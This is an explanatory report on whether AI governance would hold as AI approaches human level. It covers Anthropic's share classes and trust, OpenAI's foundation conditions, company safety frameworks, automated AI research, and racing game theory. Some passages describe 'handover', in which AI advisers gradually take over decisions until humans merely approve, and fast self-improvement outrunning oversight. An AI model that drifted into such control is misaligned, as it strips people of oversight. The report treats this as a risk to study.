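# Whether governance would break down as AI approaches human level, and who would make the final decisions

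## The question and the terms it needs

AI governance is the set of rules and bodies that determine who may build and use artificial intelligence, and on what conditions. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. There are only a few, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Boards, trusts, regulators, legislatures and treaties already constrain these developers or might one day do so. The question is whether such constraints would hold as AI approaches human ability, when a few decisions will have enormous stakes and there may be little time to make them. Some people expect governance to break down, leaving the final decisions to whoever controls the AI, who would answer to nobody and might be careless of the danger. Others think the institutions will cope.

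Suppose a company has just trained its best model, which is so good at AI research that using it would speed up development of the next one. Internal tests have produced worrying but ambiguous results, and a rival is a few weeks behind. Deciding whether to continue raises most of the difficult questions about governance: who may order a stop, who could enforce the order, and whether anyone outside the company would know the matter had come up.

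Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publicly made a milder version of this decision in November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model (the long first stage of training) by at least six weeks. Management chose both steps and may drop them, since Amodei presented them as experiments and made no permanent commitment, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He also said that no incident prompted the delay.

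*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. It concedes that there is one outside check, because Anthropic had already told investors in its share prospectus about a delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

### The decisions and the candidates

Seven decisions matter most.

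- **Continue training:** whether to carry on with a training run, or begin the next, when results so far are troubling.
- **Deploy internally:** whether to use a model inside the company, before or without public release.
- **Release:** whether to give outsiders access.
- **Pause:** whether to stop some class of work, for a fixed time or until someone meets a condition.
- **Automate AI research:** how much of the work on the next model to hand to the current one.
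- **Respond to a model that acts without authorization:** whether to shut it down, and whom to tell.
- **Seize or nationalize a project:** whether a state takes over a company's models, computers or staff.

Internal deployment is easy to overlook because customers never see it. In November 2026 METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Much of the speed-up came from models that the public did not have. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October. A regulator whose powers began at release would have had no authority over this internal use. Amodei's outline for a law would therefore require companies to assess risk whenever they begin to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would let regulators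 block either step, Diario TI reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already describes a review before internal deployment, but the company conducts that review itself.

People in or close to the companies, public officials and bodies, or AI systems might make these decisions. The first group consists of chief executives and founders, boards and trusts, staff, and investors. Staff seldom have a vote, but they can refuse to do the work or leave. The public officials and bodies are the head of government, the security agencies, the legislatures and courts, and any international body that states agree to set up.

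Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, say that the choice to build human-level AI now belongs to "a few people at very few companies". They doubt that better company boards would help much, because no board can represent the societies that AI will change, and because tens of billions of dollars in investment will drive the agenda whatever the corporate structure. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, describes a wider group, a handful of executives and officials who meet in private.

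Some proposals would move the decision elsewhere. Under a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, Congress would make it by permanently outlawing superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a treaty with China for a joint slowdown. He expects making superintelligence safe to take many years, much longer than the American lead.

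AI systems belong on the list because people might leave major decisions to them, by choice or by drift. This is called *handover*. In the drift Lazar and Pascal describe, an AI that governs better than most humans first gets the job of carrying out rules, then of choosing which problems to tackle, and finally of setting priorities, without anybody voting to give up control. thezvi's *AI #196* records that by late November commentators were arguing openly over whether Anthropic's plans lead to handover.

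### Authority, accountability and recklessness

A *governance structure* is the set of rules and bodies that determine who may decide, who must be consulted and who can overrule a decision. It assigns *formal authority*, the right to decide under a law, charter or contract. *Effective authority* is the power to get a decision carried out, whether or not those documents grant it. Anthropic illustrates the difference. It is a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests, and an independent body, the *Long-Term Benefit Trust*, elects a majority of its board. These arrangements concern formal authority, and no charter can determine whether the board has the effective authority to halt a training run against the wishes of the chief executive, the staff and the investors.

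A body sometimes gets its effective authority from another body. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate testing and incident reports. They modelled it on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. Austin objects that FINRA works only because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, and that no comparable agency oversees the AI body. If she is right, members will be bound by its rulings only for about as long as they are willing to comply.

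An *unaccountable actor* is a decision-maker whom nobody else can overrule, remove or require to give reasons. Accountability is always to particular people. Anthropic, for example, sold shares to the public on 19 November and now answers to many investors, but most of the people who would suffer from a disaster are not among them.

A *reckless actor* is a decision-maker who imposes a serious risk on others without adequate precaution. This is a separate fault, since an elected government can be reckless and a founder whom nobody can remove may be very careful. People disagree about what counts as adequate. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls building AI too fast "reckless", and Amodei thinks his company, Anthropic, has found a middle way. The day before the share sale, more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed a statement criticizing Anthropic's risk-taking.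 *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports this under a headline about recklessness, but it is not a neutral source, since the Center for AI Safety led the statement and publishes the newsletter.

People disagree about the 14-day wait in the same way. Amodei calls it a small first step. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds it hopelessly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once self-improvement takes off, in which case a 14-day wait for each would add up to twelve weeks. The fairest way to judge a charge of recklessness is probably to ask what the decision-maker knew at the time and which available precautions they passed up.

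### Five forms of breakdown

*Breakdown* means that a governance structure fails when a decision it was designed for has to be made. It can fail in five ways, and each leaves different evidence.

| Form | What happens | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Overridden | Someone more powerful reverses or ignores the responsible body | The body says no on the record, and the work goes ahead |
| Bypassed | The decision never reaches the body | Directors or regulators learn afterwards of a step that the rules required them to approve |
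| Captured | The body decides, but in the interest of those it should check | Its rulings favour the developer against its own evidence or stated purpose |
| Paralysed | The body has the matter before it and cannot decide | A vote deadlocks or a bill stalls, and the work continues by default |
| Outrun | The body acts, but too late | Its decision comes after the step it was meant to govern |

Governance has not necessarily broken down when a decision turns out badly, or when the owner of a rule changes it by the proper procedure. The second case is harder to judge for *safety frameworks*, the published policies in which developers tie safeguards to levels of model capability, because a developer writes its own framework, measures itself against it and may revise it. Anthropic's August report, for example, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the recent changes to its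 policy. A decision that no body ever had authority over is a gap in governance rather than a breakdown. A structure has held if the responsible body said no, the refusal was a serious setback for somebody, and people obeyed.

The same threshold may be a small example of AI progress outpacing a rule. Anthropic had set it at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that by then the company planned to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. In August, Anthropic said it had not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed it. Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold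 on or shortly before 10 November, nearly four months later. METR found the earlier crossing only plausible and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, so any delay probably did little harm. But the threshold was meant to give early warning, and a delay would make it much less useful for that.

People who expect breakdown tend to have more than one of these forms in mind. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes private companies racing with little outside oversight, in societies whose institutions are already weak, where no company feels able to stop alone. It expects leaders to defer to AI advisers because their competitors do, until humans only click "yes, go ahead". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worries mostly about the slowness of political institutions, which he compares to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking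 tree, who takes a day to say hello.

Yet Amodei says that with the right choices "we can make [the risks] very small". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes this and complains that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. Lazar and Pascal, who are critical of the present arrangement, point to human cloning as a technology that societies decided to hold back. The two camps may also be right about different bodies, since AI could move too fast for Congress while a company's board keeps control.

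### How close AI is to human level in late 2026

*Human-level AI* is AI that does most intellectual work about as well as skilled people, though definitions vary. Lazar and Pascal require it to perform every cognitive function at least as well as the median human. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, reserves "superintelligence" for a system more capable than large organizations of humans. The developers' own figures are narrower and measure how much of the work of AI research AI now does, the ability that most directly affects how fast AI advances. In *recursive self-improvement*, AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. In the full version, no human takes part.

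Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). In a public document in August, it had said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of that document, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

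The caveat did not last the autumn. METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

- Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.
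- On Anthropic's version of a standard capability index, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- The same calculation with models from all developers gave only 1.4.
- METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

The Indian Express also reports that users of the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. These were informal polls, and the gap between 12 and 2 is a good reason not to treat such answers as a measure of overall progress.

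Anthropic then changed its position. On 9 November it judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the doubling threshold, but called that judgment uncertain. In a stock-market filing the next day, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Humans still direct the work. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized METR as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

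An outsider can check rather little of this. METR discloses at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish's reasons were commercial secrecy and the fear of giving rivals a road map. METR could still publish its view that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", which KSL reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. So in 2026 the company would know, as would a few invited outsiders whose evidence it may redact.

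Forecasts vary widely. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028. Genewein and colleagues think human-level AI may arrive within the decade or take longer, and they explain why the timing is hard to predict. Computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year, spending on hardware 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms 3 times. Together, these multiply *effective compute* by roughly 11 each year, which the team rounds down to 10. Nobody knows how that growth converts into ability. If each new gain in ability needs ten times the compute of the last, progress stays steady. If AI also speeds up the research, growth could keep accelerating until some bottleneck stops it. That might produce a *fast transition*, from roughly human-level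 to far stronger AI within months or a few years. The outrun form of breakdown depends heavily on which of these happens, while capture and paralysis can occur at any speed.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The 14-day rule illustrates what each kind of evidence can and cannot establish. Legal documents and published policies can show who wrote the rule and who may cancel it, but not whether anyone would obey it under pressure. A formal model can work out whether waiting makes sense for a company with a rival close behind, but the result is only as reliable as the model's assumptions about what each side knows and wants. Conceptual arguments can identify ways for the rule to fail that nobody has seen yet, though they are poor guides to how likely each one is.

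Conduct is the best evidence of effective authority, especially when someone gave up money or position to be cautious. But the companies hold most of the records, and the hardest decisions have not come up yet. Historical cases are complete, so they show who decided and what followed, but there are few of them, and people tend to pick the ones that suit their argument. A role-play exercise can show which options someone acting as chief executive forgets under pressure, without putting a real company at risk. Surveys record what people expect or want, but most respondents will never have to make the decision.

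## Who holds the final say on paper

The legal documents of most frontier developers give control to the founders, and outside shareholders cannot outvote them. Anthropic and OpenAI have each also put a body with a public mission above the board of directors. Fortune (2026) counts only three companies that have installed guardians able to override investors in a for-profit business. One of the three failed, one "already melted down once", and the third is Anthropic. Because these arrangements have such a short track record, their exact terms matter more than they would at an ordinary company.

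### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes five classes of common stock. The main terms were the same in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, two days before trading began.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
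| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The Class F share decides most questions that come to a shareholder vote, and issuing new stock cannot dilute its voting power. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder who stays has one vote on how to use the share, and a majority of the seven directs it, so four people can win any general vote. If no majority of founders agrees, the share's votes follow the split among the public's Class A votes, Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark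 Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

Dario Amodei has only one of those seven votes. He owns about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this arrangement with SpaceX, whose listing concentrated power in Elon Musk. But the seven have worked together for years and all left OpenAI to start Anthropic, so they may be a weak check on one another.

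They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% and keep a say over the controlling vote. Having less money at stake may make them more willing to accept a costly pause, but it also means they would lose little of their own money if they ran the company badly.

Investors still have some influence. Under Delaware law, shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, but people who own no shares cannot. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough.

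Anthropic's contracts with suppliers commit it to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Of that, $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so these bills would not rule out a short pause, but a long one would be ruinous unless the suppliers agreed to wait.

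### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

The trust elects four of the board's seven directors, and the Class F share gives the founders the deciding vote on the other three.

*Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), lists who held the board seats on 7 October, before the company went public. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, represented the common shareholders, and Yasmin Razavi represented the preferred shareholders. The trust's directors were Reed Hastings of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan of Novartis and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

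The empty seat mattered because it left three directors on each side, so the board could tie. Under the charter of the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust's directors could therefore have lost to Amodei's casting vote, even though the trust had the right to elect a majority. The trust could have fixed this at any time by filling the seat. Anthropic has since had to amend its charter to create the Class F share, and the tie-break rule may have changed too.

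NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust also cannot dismiss Amodei directly. It would need four directors willing to vote him out, and would have to replace some of the current ones if necessary. Two of the trust's directors, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee, KSL reports. Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating and governance committee, which Nasdaq would normally require to be independent. Anthropic is exempt from that rule as a "controlled company" because the trust controls most of the board seats.

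### The trustees and their powers

The trust should have five trustees, and in late October it had four. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs a global health charity, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees should have, yet none of the four made a career in it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not a safety body. That may be too harsh, since the trustees' main job is to judge directors. But judging directors might require deciding whether a safety test was adequate, and the trustees would then depend on other people's advice.

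Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who drafted the arrangement, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. The trustees may ask the company for any information reasonably suited to their purpose, but the company may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' secrets or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. The company must also warn the trust before certain major steps. In the charter that loops read, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares.

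Anthropic wanted the trust for extreme events and does not expect it to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. One example it gives is making sure leaders evaluate future models for catastrophic risk instead of putting first place in the market above everything else. But the trustees would have to notice when a decision involves a dangerous model, and it may look like an ordinary product decision until rather late.

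### Who can overrule the trust

Morley and colleagues describe three ways of amending the trust's powers under the original design:

- The trustees and the stockholders agree to the change.
- The trustees and the company's directors agree, but only until the trustees gain the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders makes the change without the trustees' consent.

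If the original terms still apply, directors can no longer approve a change in place of the stockholders, because the trustees now elect a majority of the directors. A stockholder supermajority was meant as a failsafe against the trustees. The lawyers explain that the required supermajority grows over time, but they do not give the percentages.

The charter that loops read before the listing gave shareholders no way to override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes. loops presumes that the power to dissolve the trust is in the trust agreement, which was not public. The lawyers' account supports that guess, since they list the trust agreement among the documents that contained the amendment rules. The trust is also party to a voting agreement that was not public at the time and might restrict whom it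 can appoint.

Mowshowitz claims that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The founders might need that help because they have a majority of the votes on their own, but not two-thirds. Together they hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, according to the prospectus figures that Financial Express reprints. The offer price of $83 valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, which implies some 13 billion shares outstanding, so the founders own roughly an eighth. Adding an eighth of the remaining 49.9% to their 50.1% gives them about 56% of a general vote, and in practice somewhat more, because Class N shares do not vote. The trust agreement could also count the votes differently, for instance class by class.

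The cover of Anthropic's prospectus says the employees vote on "certain limited matters" but doesn't list them. It also says the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove Anthropic's directors, which leaves room for exceptions. The terms for ending the employees' shares are better evidence for Mowshowitz. If too few founders remain, Anthropic eventually redeems both the founders' share and the employees' shares for nothing, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. It is hard to see why the employees' shares would disappear along with the founders' power unless the two worked together.

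His claim is therefore probably right, though the cover terms do not prove it. Even so, it concerns taking away the trust's powers. Nothing in those terms allows founders and employees to overrule a single decision by the trustees while leaving the trust intact. Abolishing or rewriting the trust would be much more conspicuous than overruling one decision, especially for a company that advertises its safety, and this gives the trust some protection that is not in any document.

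### When the founders leave

Founder control ends if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in their joint company for 90 consecutive days. A 450-day transition follows before the Class F share disappears, International Business Times reports. Before the filing, CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO* described a related requirement that three founders each keep a minimum number of shares.

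The trust's share never expires, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that. The board would also divide into three groups of similar size, with staggered three-year terms. KSL compares this to the US Senate and explains that companies once used such boards to resist hostile takeovers. Even if someone not committed to the mission obtained the Class T share, directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions.

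These rules matter if human-level AI takes decades. The two periods total 540 days, about a year and a half, and a fast transition might be shorter. In that case, the founders in charge at the start would very likely still be in charge at the end.

### OpenAI's foundation and the 2025 conditions

OpenAI started as a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which controls a public benefit corporation. In the October 2025 restructuring, the foundation received about 26% of the company's shares and Microsoft about 27%. Regardless of the size of its stake, the foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. Anthropic divides that power between a trust and seven founders.

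The attorneys general of Delaware and California oversee charities and could have fought the restructuring in court. They agreed not to oppose it on certain conditions. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, listed hers in a statement that October:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.
- A safety and security committee of the foundation oversees how the company develops and deploys models. It can demand safeguards, and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
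- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, whose meetings he may attend as an observer.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must be people who do not sit on the company's board.
- The attorney general receives notice before any significant change in governance.

Apart from the one-year deadline, which fell in October 2026, these are continuing duties. The rule about considering only the mission is stricter than the duty of Anthropic's directors, who must weigh the mission against profit. An OpenAI director who allowed a dangerous release because rivals were gaining customers would breach the condition. The breach would be hard to prove, because the director could say that the mission itself required OpenAI to stay ahead.

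The structure's main weakness in 2025 was that all the foundation's directors except Kolter also sat on the board they were supposed to supervise, so they had little reason to overrule it. Two separate directors are an improvement, but still a small minority. Only the attorneys general are truly outside the structure. They can go to court over broken promises, but a lawsuit would probably take longer than the decision to release a model.

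OpenAI's contract with Microsoft set out who would decide whether OpenAI had reached *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), its term for AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Originally, OpenAI's nonprofit board was to decide. Under the October 2025 version, OpenAI would make the declaration and an independent panel of experts would verify it. The decision affected Microsoft's licences and its share of revenue. The contract did not give the panel or anyone else the power to stop a training run, and the two companies could renegotiate the clause between themselves.

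OpenAI also has a 2018 charter, a statement of principles that Amodei mostly wrote while he worked there, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first. But the charter does not assign anyone to decide whether a rival qualifies, so a chief executive who disliked helping a rival could always find a reason to say it did not.

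In 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and he was back within five days. On paper, the directors had the right to dismiss him. Anthropic's general counsel then assured worried investors that the same thing could not happen at his company. But Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust also depends on people accepting its decisions, and those people could make the decisions very hard to carry out.

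### Founders elsewhere, and the state in China

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has no trust or foundation above its board. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a little over half of the votes, mostly through shares that carry ten votes each. Neither runs the company, but they can choose its directors if they vote together. At Meta, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg can choose the directors alone. He has about 60% of the votes, according to Webull, so he can replace the board that could dismiss him. Musk's AI company is now part of SpaceX, where he is chief executive and holds shares with extra votes.

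A founder who cannot lose his job may find it easier to stop a profitable project than a chief executive who must please investors every quarter. But shareholders and directors have no formal remedy if he decides to continue it.

Internal control looks similar at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, held a large majority of the company in early 2025. But the state has more formal power over it. Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, a company that offers the public a service able to influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms. Regulators can order changes or suspend the service. A 2017 law also requires all organizations to assist state intelligence work.

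Yet the 2023 rules exclude AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in mainland China, so DeepSeek would not need approval under them before its own researchers used a new model. The Chinese government has many other ways to make a company obey, so Liang would be unwise to rely on the exemption if officials wanted him to stop.

### Who signs under the safety frameworks

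Shareholders and boards rarely decide whether a particular model is safe enough. Companies assign that decision in their safety frameworks, generally to their own executives.

Under Anthropic's policy of October 2024, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of applying the policy, had the final say on whether safeguards were strong enough to proceed with training or deployment. They informed the board and the trust before going ahead. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the trust. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but the trust has never had to sign off on a model.

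Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. Because the group reports to the person it advises, it cannot block the decision. The board's safety committee oversees the process.

Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 assigns internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council, to approve the plan for handling a dangerous capability. Meta's framework of the same month lets a leadership team decide whether to release a model. Both companies kept the whole process in-house, under managers whom the board can overrule. At Meta, whichever manager signs, Zuckerberg has the final say.

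### One objection at two companies

Suppose the safety lead at one of these companies has seen the ambiguous test results and does not want researchers to use the new model to build its successor, but the chief executive does.

At Anthropic, the safety lead would take the objection first to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If that officer and Amodei both thought the safeguards adequate, work could begin. The objection would be considered further only if someone took it to the directors, most naturally to Narasimhan and Liddell on the safety and risk committee. They could ask the full board to vote, and the board has the authority to order management to stop.

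With all seven seats filled, the trust's four directors could win that vote against the other three. If one of the trust's seats were empty and the old tie-break still applied, they would need a vote from the other side. Otherwise the vote would tie, and Amodei would settle a dispute about his own decision. A disagreement over safety would probably not count as a conflict of interest. The trustees could then appoint a fourth director, or replace any of their directors who had sided with management, and ask for another vote, but they could not order the researchers to stop. Shareholders do not vote on the use of a model, so the founders' 50.1% would not help Amodei in this vote, though it would help anyone who wanted to change the trust afterwards.

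The safety lead at OpenAI would take the objection to the Safety Advisory Group. If the group agreed and Altman overruled it, Kolter's committee could now step in directly, without replacing any directors, which is an advantage over Anthropic's trust. But Jennings's statement explicitly lets the committee halt *releases*, and this model would stay inside the company. Altman's lawyers could argue that internal use is not a release. The committee's lawyers could reply that the committee also oversees development and may demand any safeguards it thinks necessary, which might include keeping the model switched off. If the dispute continued, the foundation could remove the company's directors, but most of them would have to vote on their own removal.

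Neither safety lead can be sure that the objection will reach anyone above the chief executive. The trust's right to request information helps only if the trustees know what to ask for, and Kolter can raise a matter only if he hears of it. The safety lead may also lose their job for bypassing the chief executive. Unless someone orders a halt at the start, researchers could keep using the model while the directors argue. If the argument lasted a month, the researchers might finish much of the work that the safety lead wanted to prevent.

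The table sets out formal authority only, using the 2024 and 2025 frameworks for the executives' part.

| Decision | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic trains a model or deploys it internally | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A majority of the board; the trust only by changing its directors |
| Anthropic dismisses its chief executive | The board | Nobody directly; the trust can replace four directors and the founders the other three |
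| Anthropic's trust loses its powers | Trustees and stockholders together, or a stockholder supermajority under the original terms | Nobody, once the required majority agrees |
| OpenAI releases a model | Chief executive or his delegate | The foundation's safety committee; the company's board |
| OpenAI deploys a model internally | Chief executive or his delegate | The company's board; the safety committee by demanding safeguards, though its power to halt is explicit only for releases |
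| OpenAI changes its company directors | The foundation | A court, if the change breaks the law or the 2025 conditions |
| Google DeepMind proceeds with a risky model | Internal councils and executives | Alphabet's board, which Page and Brin can replace |
| Meta releases a model | A leadership team under Zuckerberg | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace |
| DeepSeek offers a model to the Chinese public | Its management | State regulators |
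| DeepSeek uses a model internally | Its management | No regulator under the 2023 rules, though the state has other powers |

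## What game theory says about caution under competition

Suppose the directors in that dispute have the authority to stop the new model. With a rival a few weeks behind, they may still fear that stopping would only let someone less careful finish first. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, can be used to work out when this fear leads sensible people to take risks that none of them would take alone.

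### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that later papers cite. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of caution, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

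Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not mind which team succeeds safely, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. The leader's best choice follows in four steps:

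1. If the leader chooses caution *s*, the follower can win only by choosing slightly less than *s* − *d*.
2. If the follower does that, its expected payoff is about *s* − *d*.
3. If the follower lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader's AI is safe with probability *s*.
4. Overtaking therefore pays if *s* − *d* is more than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

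So the leader can raise its caution to *d*/*e* before the follower has a reason to overtake. It has no reason to choose less, since caution makes its own success more likely. Its best choice is exactly *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula with less of the working. For a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity (*e*) | Leader's caution | Risk of disaster |
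|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

When enmity is 1, the follower gains nothing from the leader's success and would accept almost any risk to win. The leader therefore has to cut its caution until the follower could not overtake it even by taking no precautions. A tie is worse still, because the formula sets caution at zero when there is no lead, even if enmity is slight.

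The leader in this model knows the odds and would much rather be safe, so a prudent board would make the same choice as a bold chief executive unless it minded losing less. OpenAI's 2018 promise to help a rival that came close to AGI first was in effect a promise of low enmity. A follower that kept such a promise would let the leader be careful.

### More teams and better information

Armstrong and colleagues also let chance set the teams' capabilities and vary what the teams know about them. Suppose enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly over a range twice as wide as the range of caution. The paper's formulas then give these risks of disaster:

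| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams make a close finish more likely, which explains most of the difference between the columns. More surprisingly, information also tends to increase the risk. A leader that can see a rival just behind knows it has to cut corners to stay ahead, while a team that does not know where it stands gains little on average by doing so. Both patterns have exceptions. If enmity is low and skill counts for little, the race can be safer when everyone knows everything than when teams know only their own strength. If teams know only their own strength and skill counts for a lot, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that did not need to cut corners.

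The paper suggests that teams merge, share technology or agree on common aims. It acknowledges that secrecy, which the table seems to support, would make it harder for rivals to trust each other.

### Careful people acting separately

Actors who all want the common good can still cause a bad outcome. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a case where each actor can take a step that affects everyone and uses their own judgment about whether to take it. A harmful step then happens if even one of them overestimates its value enough to take it, a problem known as the *unilateralist's curse*.

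If each of *n* independent actors wrongly proceeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one proceeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 5%, that chance is 23% for five actors and 40% for ten. In the paper's example, the harm is as large as a typical error of judgment, so each actor has a 16% chance of wrongly proceeding. With four actors, the chance that at least one proceeds is then about one half.

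The formula assumes the actors' mistakes are independent. AI companies hire from one another and run similar tests, so their mistakes probably overlap. If ten companies always made the same mistakes, the chance that any of them wrongly proceeded would fall back to 5%, but in those cases all ten would proceed.

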